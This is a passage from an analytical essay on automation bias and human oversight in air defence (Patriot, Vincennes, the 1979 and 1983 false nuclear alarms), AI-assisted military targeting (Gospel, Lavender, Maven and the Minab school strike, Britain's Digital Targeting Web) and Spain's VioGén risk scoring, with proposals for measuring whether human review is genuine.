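Accounts of what happened differ. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command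 centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found breaches of standard launch procedures.

According to Hawley, people trusted the false track, but nobody knowingly decided to fire. The officer had misunderstood how the machine would respond to his order. The safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident therefore contributed to the second.

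Another problem, according to Central Command's summary, was that the operators became increasingly confident because the batteries agreed with each other. Agreement between machines is strong evidence only if their mistakes have different causes. Suppose each battery shows a false track on one night in 100. If the errors are independent, two batteries will both show one on the same night only once in 10,000 nights. If the same interference affects both, it could still happen about once in 100 nights.

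*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged exercises and tests in the region had already shown that Patriot identified too few aircraft. The briefing recommended operating the system manually. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. He says that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army instead cut operators' training and the experience level of its crews. He concludes that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

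But the automation also did its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents: encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, the different air defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's operating procedures were poorly suited to the war. The largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, when an operator who trusts the system too little could get people killed too.

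### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracks, identification signals and weapons control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could reconstruct the event almost second by second because Aegis had recorded its own data and the buttons operators pressed.

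The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily from Bandar Abbas inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The mistake about its identity began with a separate IFF device. An operator selected the aircraft as it took off, but the area that the device was interrogating did not move with it and stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The device probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there, which atmospheric conditions carried further than usual, and displayed a code that the crew associated with F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large screen in front of the captain. The screen displayed this human guess prominently but could not show the aircraft's altitude in real time. The altitude, which might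 have cast doubt on the guess, was on smaller consoles.

The crew also had other reasons to expect an attack. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. The control room did have an airline schedule, but the flight was running 27 minutes late. One officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

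Seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the missiles' impact. Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and spent much of that time on the gun battle. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. In the last half-minute or so, he heard that the aircraft was descending. He fired when it was about ten miles away.

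| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's data | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 nautical miles | 8,400 feet, rising to about 10,000 | Beginning to descend |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories probably formed afterwards. The investigators found that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea. But a petty officer had been reporting a descent before Rogers fired. He may have been reading out the distance, which was falling, and people took it for altitude. Medical officers who examined the case proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already sure of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it.

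Confusion over track numbers might also have contributed. The airliner was briefly numbered 4474 before being renumbered 4131. An operator later called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. A crew member recalled the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The similarity between the recalled speed and the other aircraft's speed could be a coincidence. The investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131 on the data link.

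The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Her captain judged it no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, was not emitting fighter radar signals and was probably a type with little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The Sides was not in a gun battle with boats, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that the available information allowed a better judgement.

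The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if it had been his only source of information. The officer advising him on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it, because he trusted the people reporting a descent. Relying more on the machine would probably have helped, which is the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from the Patriot cases. However, the error had started with a wrong IFF reading, and the label on the large screen had kept displaying it.

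The crew identified the aircraft themselves, and misreported its altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, so Kahn and colleagues are wrong to say that the crew rejected a correct identification. Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive, given the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal.

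When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigators had blamed the operators, but they and Crowe also asked for better displays, including one that showed altitude on the large screen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, which the American investigators denied.

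### The false attack warning of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and other command posts. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system by mistake. The scenario was designed to look like a real attack, so an officer could not have detected the error by studying the screen.

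The duty officers at NORAD, however, could check directly with the operators of the satellites and radars that should have detected the launches. Those operators reported no missiles. Within six to eight minutes, depending on the account, the officers concluded that there was no attack. A Soviet missile could cross the Arctic in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner, so these minutes were a large part of the time available to respond.

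Meanwhile, other parts of the military had begun to act on the warning. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Commanders could reverse these precautions, but not a missile launch. The officers at NORAD treated the display as one piece of evidence and looked for another that did not depend on the same computer. This was a better check than the Patriot operators had, because the same interference could have affected all their batteries.

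The General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, reviewed the warning system in 1981. It confirmed that test data had reached the live system, and NORAD moved such testing to a separate site. Declassified letters show that engineers could not reproduce exactly how the fault occurred. In another declassified document, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that complacency about handling them disturbed him. Officers who see many false alarms may get good at rejecting them but also become slow to recognise a real one.

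### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Evidence for the event comes from General Yuri Votintsev as well as from Petrov. Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the event public in the 1990s and confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly. The usual technical explanation is that the satellites' sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. But no official inquiry as full as the one on the Vincennes is public, and most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

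By Petrov's own account, the system rated the warning's reliability as high, and he made up his mind within about five minutes. He said that he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he distrusted a system brought into service too early, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The radar could not yet have detected missiles so far away, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence at that stage. Petrov told the American journalist David Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut, and elsewhere said the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He is also the source for the report that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook.

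Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and other people would have had to make further decisions before the Soviet Union retaliated. The common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several systems, though it was defending its own government's safeguards. If Petrov had reported that the attack was real, his report would have reached the people making those decisions at a very tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

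Petrov and the officers in Colorado both used context that the computer lacked. The officers consulted other sensors, while Petrov relied mostly on his idea of how an American attack ought to look. The crew of the Vincennes also relied on their idea of how an Iranian attack would look. Petrov was right and the crew was wrong partly because his expectations made him doubt the alarm, while theirs made them see a threat. Telling operators to use their judgement therefore won't reliably protect anyone unless the operators also have the time and means to test their beliefs.

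### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Sorting the cases by whether the machine was right, and whether people acted on it, shows how much information is missing.

| | People acted on the output | People acted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct | Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi missiles | The Vincennes, on altitude |
| Output wrong | The Tornado and the F/A-18 | The false warnings of 1979 and 1983 |

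The rate at which operators wrongly defer to a machine is the number of times they followed a wrong output divided by the number of wrong outputs they could have discovered were wrong. The Patriot inquiries document two cases in which crews followed a wrong output, but not how many discoverable errors crews faced in total. The rate would be 50 per cent if they had faced four and caught two, but 1 per cent if they had faced 200 and caught 198. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, so the shootdowns were probably not the only errors, but the total remains unknown.

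Patriot's record in 2003 can also be measured in ways that make the system look reckless or extremely safe, but none of these measures shows what operators did when it was wrong. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Those two shootdowns occurred over 41,000 coalition flights, a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation lower still.

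Incidents also become famous because of how they ended. A crew that ignores a false track rarely faces an inquiry. The Navy did investigate after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a carrier in its own strike group in December 2024. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the cruiser also narrowly missed another aircraft. Such an investigation can explain one night in detail without showing how the same ship handled ambiguous contacts on other nights.

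The nuclear cases are also biased because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States or the Soviet Union, so every warning of one has been false. An officer who automatically dismissed every warning would have been right each time, but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack. The two false alarms show that people can correctly overrule a machine, but not that they can tell a false warning from a real one.

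A useful record would include every alert, not just those that led to a launch. It would have to show what the system displayed and its confidence level, what else the operator could see, how much time there was, what the operator did, and what the object turned out to be. Some of this data has existed for decades. A 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine evaluations of warning data at NORAD over 18 months, and another 147 in which officers had to consider whether there was a threat. These counts would still need to be matched with what each officer first believed and why. Aegis recorded individual button presses in 1988, so researchers could see whether an officer had looked at the altitude before accepting someone else's report of it.

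Even complete logs would contain few real attacks, so armed forces would also need to add false tracks and simulated attacks to exercises without telling crews which were which. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, later suggested flying some target drones on airliner routes during live missile exercises, with the right identification codes and close to simulated enemies. Hawley says errors like those of 2003 still occur in Patriot tests, especially when events depart from the script. If testers counted the errors that crews caught as well as those they missed, they could estimate how often operators wrongly defer to the machine, at least under test conditions.

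## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and British planning

Staff who plan air strikes usually have more control over their pace than air defence crews, who hurry because a missile may be about to hit them. The planners' main difficulty used to be finding enough targets, but software has made that easier. If an army finds targets a hundred times faster but has no more people to examine them, each examination gets shorter, even if the rules still require an officer to approve every strike.

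The most time that reviewers can spend on each case is easy to work out:

seconds per case = (reviewers × hours each works × 3,600) ÷ cases

Ten reviewers working eight hours have 48 minutes for each case if there are 100 cases, but about 29 seconds if there are 10,000. Reports about fast targeting often give the number of cases and the hours but leave out the number of reviewers, which can greatly change the time available for each case.

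### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military's Habsora system, known in English as the Gospel, combines intelligence and points analysts to objects that may be connected with armed groups. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) traces the best-known claim about its speed to Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. He said that in the Gaza operation of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day", compared with 50 per year previously. Over a full year that would be a 730-fold increase in targets found, not in attacks. A hundred targets a day is about one every 14 minutes, which a few shifts of analysts could examine with some care.

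A second system, Lavender, identifies suspected militants. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described it in April 2024, based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. According to GreatReporter's summary, the officers said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

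The exact data Lavender uses are not public. Human Rights Watch studied Israeli military publications and found methods that could link someone to militants based on whom he knew, which chat groups he was in, or how often he changed his phone or address. These signs resemble the habits SKYNET looked for, and the war in Gaza makes them even less reliable, because people who flee their homes change address and people who lose a phone borrow a relative's. If Lavender uses such signs, the war would have made more civilians look suspicious, so any error rate measured beforehand would have been too low.

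One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each proposed target and had "zero added value as a human", apart from stamping his approval. *The Kill Chain on Your Energy Bill*, a polemical British commentary by the Rational Forum, summarises the same testimony and says that officers used the time to confirm that the target was male. They did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. This check would catch a woman on the list, but not a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas.

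Checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. Checking them for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under two weeks. Qualified analysts may have been scarce, and ten minutes might still be too short to investigate a person's life. But the length of the list doesn't by itself explain the 20-second checks, because commanders could have assigned more people to them or attacked fewer targets.

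The officers also said an internal assessment found that about one identification in ten was wrong, a figure nobody outside the military has audited. Unlike a seller's claim of 95 per cent accuracy, it already accounts for the base rate, because it is a share of the people flagged. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. No error rate has been published for the targets that Israeli analysts chose without Lavender, so the software may have been more accurate than they were. It could still have caused more mistakes in total because its list was so long. A list of 500 names with twice the error rate would contain only 100 wrong ones.

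Two of the officers alleged that early in the war, the rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. At the lower limit, ten attacks would be expected to kill 150 civilians and the ten intended targets, so if one target had been misidentified, the dead would be nine operatives and 151 other people. These figures illustrate the alleged rule and don't estimate actual deaths, since many attacks may have been well below the limit. On this account, commanders rather than software set the limit, but an officer who accepted both the limit and the named target had very little left to decide.

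The Israeli military disputes this account. In an explanation published in June 2024, it said that analysts must independently investigate Habsora's suggestions and get approval from an authorised officer. It said its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and do not select targets autonomously. It described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that a person's presence in it was not enough to make him a lawful target.

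Much of the military's denial and much of the officers' testimony could both be true, because the military described what its procedures require and the officers described what they did under pressure. A rule that an analyst must investigate does not show how long he took, nor can testimony from six anonymous officers establish how typical their experience was. Records of which files analysts opened before each approval could settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military would have to release them or let an outside body examine them.

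### Maven and the opening of the Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US Defense Department effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, now combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders can use it for everything from targeting to directing an operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Several former senior military officials work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running from inside US Central Command's headquarters in Tampa.

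Maven also uses language models. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says that Maven was running Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war with Iran and helped to generate and prioritise targets. Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has since said in a sworn declaration quoted by The Rational Forum that Maven also integrates xAI's Grok. These accounts don't show what either model wrote about any particular target, or whether an officer relied on it.

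A proposed target traditionally passed through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

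Several published figures suggest how fast such systems operate. One comes from Ukraine, whose government says that its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Dividing the time by the number of targets gives very different intervals:

| Claim | Average interval | What the claim counts |
|---|---|---|
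| Gospel, 100 targets a day | 14 minutes | Targets produced |
| Iran war, 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 173 seconds | Targets struck |
| Iran war, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | Targets struck |
| Maven, 80 targets an hour | 45 seconds | Targets signed off |
| Ukraine's DELTA, 2,000 strikes a day | 43 seconds | Successful strikes |

War on the Rocks treats the 86 seconds as the time available for each targeting decision. That would be right if one person had made all the decisions in sequence, without a break. If twenty teams had shared the work, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target. Planners had also begun work before the first missile was launched, so they had more than 24 hours. The Ukrainian figure is even less informative about review, because many units along a long front were firing at once.

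The 45-second figure, which Schwarz and Renic used against Heller, is more relevant because it is based on approvals. But a sign-off might follow hours of work by other people, and 45 seconds could be enough to confirm that they had done it, though not if each person assumed that somebody else had checked the evidence. The officials' account is more troubling than any of the averages because it describes hours being reduced to minutes in the earlier work on which a quick approval depends.

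Speed also threatens the judgement about whether a lawful strike should go ahead, which has no correct answer. In British targeting doctrine, as War on the Rocks explains, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be legal but would almost certainly end the secret ceasefire talks he is involved in. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination. An officer who knows all this may still find the decision hard. If she instead sees the compound as one line in a ranked list, with a casualty estimate below the threshold, she may never realise that there is a policy question to consider.

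Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics of the Pentagon's approach made a similar point at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. They said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the causes comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whom the Los Angeles Times quotes anonymously.

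The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

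The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and Central Command wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's naval division was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. No one stopped the strike during the remaining stages of the kill chain.

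Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

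The Pentagon's civilian harm specialists never looked at the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and would have included mapping the civilian surroundings. The newspaper says it is unclear whether this would have raised questions about the school.

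Public evidence supports some claims about the strike much better than others:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Officials in the investigation, analysts who examined the fragments, and UN investigators |
| The targeting database was out of date | Officials in the investigation, supported by satellite images of the site |
| Maven processed the old classification and the site became a recommended target | Officials in the investigation |
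| Some staff relied on Maven to catch such errors | Officials in the investigation, who could not say why |
| An AI model chose the school by itself | No public evidence |
| A slower or fuller review would have saved the children | Plausible but untested |

The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also stresses that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding to attack a school. It notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. If this was true of Minab, people with that authority approved an attack on a school because they had not found out what it was.

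Old data can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American databases still placed at its previous address. At Minab, the software may have contributed by giving people a reason to think that someone or something had already checked. This resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's experiments.

Such a mistaken belief can lead a planner to greatly underestimate how many target records are out of date. Suppose one record in 50 is outdated, and the planner believes the software flags 90 per cent of those. The planner will expect about two outdated records among 1,000 unflagged targets, but if the software has no such check, there will be about 20.

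Trusting Maven about whether a building is a school would not, strictly, give it techno-authority, because that is a question of fact. But an army must also decide how much checking it owes the people inside before it fires, which is a moral and legal question. Staff who accepted the absence of a warning from Maven as sufficient let the software determine the answer, although nobody appears to have assigned it that role.

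The official American account is incomplete. President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no updates to announce at this time". Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included language meant to force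 disclosure.

The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at Lamerd, where another strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission said that the failure to verify the target at Minab "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's finding depends on the duty to verify a target, so it would apply whether the error began with a person or with software.

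### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building its own targeting network. *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, a case study by the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes a network that will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (mostly weapons). If a drone found a vehicle, for example, the network could offer an officer a choice of artillery, aircraft or a missile from a ship. According to POST, it will be a series of connected systems rather than one product, with the first elements due in 2026. A defence official told Rozouvan (2025), in *UK SDR 2025*, that the design draws on lessons from Ukraine, Gaza and other conflicts.

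The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out some of the ministry's design principles, tells developers to "assume automation; prove trust". Systems should be designed to operate at machine speed, with explainable outputs and audit trails that nobody can alter. Developers should also use "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into software so that it applies them automatically. Like Arkin's governor, such a rule could block an attack on any building listed as a school. It would not have protected the school at Minab, because the database listed the building as a military facility.

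On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported that slides about the programme contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". If the phrase applied to choosing and attacking targets, it would mean that a person normally takes no part in either. It would be unremarkable if it described how software sorts images or passes messages between headquarters.

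Calling in a human only for exceptions can work well if the system flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. But the human never reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and refers the 100 least certain to an officer. If 20 of the wrong ones are among those 100, an officer who judges every referred case correctly will catch 20 mistakes, and the other 30 will go through. Minab could easily have been a mistake of this second kind, since the site had a clear military classification and no warning attached.

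The ministry's general position is that people must remain involved. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports a parliamentary answer in which Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, said that decisions to use force must keep human responsibility and accountability. He promised "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets. That wording is broad enough to cover both an officer who studies each target for an hour and one who sets the system's limits on Monday and reads a summary on Friday.

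The commitment may also be weakening. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose the targets. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the paper that he always says there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", referring to exceptional circumstances. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British official who reasoned that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

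The British Army is buying software to support targeting decisions. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes Asgard, a programme with more than £1 billion in funding. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop tools for Asgard over four years, under a framework that covers the "Decide" part of the "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle. The ministry says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. Decision-support software would be consistent with that statement even if officers accepted every recommendation it made.

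Outsiders can see little of how this will work in practice. When the ministry published its AI policy in 2022, it had an ethics panel that could only advise. Such a panel can question only the designs that officials choose to show it. *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, lists British military AI programmes and says that the ministry refused to give details. The same group's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* uses the American findings as a warning about Britain's Digital Targeting Web. The comparison raises fair questions about stale data and misplaced trust, but the British network has no comparable record of strikes by which to judge it.

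### The military case for speed

Some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each response, and POST cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences against them. Britain operates one, the Phalanx gun system. A ship's crew might be killed if they stopped to examine each incoming missile. The targets are also usually objects in the air with few civilians around, although the Patriot and Vincennes cases show that this assumption can fail badly.

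CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes a US Army report that calls Iran's opening assault of the war on American bases the "most intense sustained aerial attack" on US forces since the Second World War. Allied forces intercepted most of it. One drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. It arrived undetected, so faster approval would not have stopped it. Survivors blamed poor fortifications and a lack of defences against drones.

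The argument for attacking quickly is that destroying a launcher prevents it from firing its missiles. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, so an army that takes an hour to approve the strike may miss it. But planners can review a fixed target long before a strike, even when the strike itself must be fast. The building at Minab had been in the database for years. The planners may have needed to strike it at the same moment as hundreds of other targets to achieve surprise, but they could have examined it months before.

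Defenders of these systems also expect them to be more precise. The Israeli military presents its tools as a way to improve intelligence and reduce mistakes, and software that compares more sources could well detect a contradiction that a tired analyst would miss. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if Palantir or the Pentagon disclosed how many errors the function had found and how many it had missed.

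A War on the Rocks article proposes going further and using an AI to constantly challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article accepts that this could create new problems, because software that sorts the options also determines which ones a commander sees. The second AI could also fail as the Patriot batteries did. If it read the same outdated database as the first, it would agree with it, which would make officers more confident without making the target any safer to attack. A program that fetched a recent satellite image would be a much better check.

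British officials make similar claims about speed and precision. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the network as promising but warns of a "dearth of outcome metrics". Shorter times from detection to strike are easy to measure and look good in a progress report, but they don't show whether forces hit the right targets or how many civilians died for each target struck.

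### How to tell whether review was real

An approval log can't show whether anyone exercised judgement, so armed forces would also need to record how often reviewers reject a recommendation, how long they spend on each case and what evidence they can see.

A rejection rate means little without the system's error rate. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers reject one in 200, they catch at most 5 per cent of the mistakes. The same rejection rate would be reassuring if only one recommendation in 200 was wrong and those were the ones reviewers rejected. Reviewers can also improve a strike without rejecting it, for example by choosing a smaller weapon or waiting until a building is empty, so the record should include those changes.

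Testers could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by planting some, like the false tracks suggested for air defence exercises. They might add a file on a former barracks that is now a clinic, with the old classification still in the database and a recent image available to anyone who looks. The software should be unable to send these planted targets to a weapon. If a unit caught 18 of 20 such files, that would be good evidence that its review worked, at least for that kind of error. If it caught only two, its review would give civilians very little protection, even if every approval had the required signatures.

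Review times need to be recorded for each target, because an average can make reviews look more or less careful than they were. If the average over 1,000 targets is 86 seconds, reviewers could have spent 86 seconds on each, or five seconds on each of 900 simple cases and nearly 14 minutes on each of the other 100. The second pattern might be sensible if the simple cases were tanks in open desert. If reviewers spend the same 20 seconds on a tank and on a family home, they probably aren't adjusting their review to what they see. Time spent on earlier checks should count too, provided the log shows who did them and what they examined.

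More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the evidence. At Minab, an officer could have spent hours studying the main database without finding the analyst's 2019 note, because it was in another system. To check a recommendation, a reviewer needs the original images and reports, their dates, and at least one source the software did not use. The log should record whether the reviewer opened this material before or after approving the strike.

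Armed forces can collect all this without publishing secret intelligence, and the audit trails planned for the Digital Targeting Web could hold much of it. The hardest thing to record is whether an officer weighed the value of the strike against the expected deaths. She could give her reasons in a sentence before she sees the system's recommendation. After a few hundred cases she might start pasting in the same sentence, but an auditor could see when that began.

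## Automated judgement in policing, welfare and the courts

A targeting officer can refuse to approve a strike, even if she rarely does. Staff in police forces, benefit offices and courts can also disagree with a computer, but their institutions often decide beforehand how hard that will be. Legislators may attach duties to a score, so that officials who raise it create more work. Managers may decide what happens to a case when a letter goes unanswered. Judges may presume that a machine was right and leave the accused to show otherwise. Under such rules, a system's output can decide a case even when nobody involved has much confidence in the system.

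### VioGén and the risk to women in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to rate the risk that a violent partner or former partner will attack a woman again. According to BOE (2026), Spain's official gazette, the system is based on a 2004 law against gender violence and a cabinet agreement of 15 December 2006. The agreement created a shared police database so that officers could assess each victim's risk and choose suitable protection. VioGén went into service in 2007.

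After a woman in Spain reports abuse, an officer fills in a questionnaire. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a version with 35 yes-or-no questions, including whether the man used a weapon, whether he was controlling and whether there were money problems. Software turns the answers into a risk level, and each level now has its own protection and monitoring measures that the police must carry out, according to the Interior Ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

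Officers can raise the risk level that VioGén assigns if they think it is too low; otherwise it stands. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that officers kept the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases. That figure comes from limited data, as The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes. It probably overstates deference, because some officers will simply agree with the result, and an officer who fears for a woman's life can get a high score without overriding anything by answering yes to every doubtful question. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers have any education in gender-based violence and that some follow the software blindly. Automation bias may not be the only reason officers keep the automatic level,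 since raising it takes effort and commits colleagues to extra work.

In 2022 an officer in Madrid went through the software's questions for Lobna Hemid. It rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, 32, to death and killed himself.

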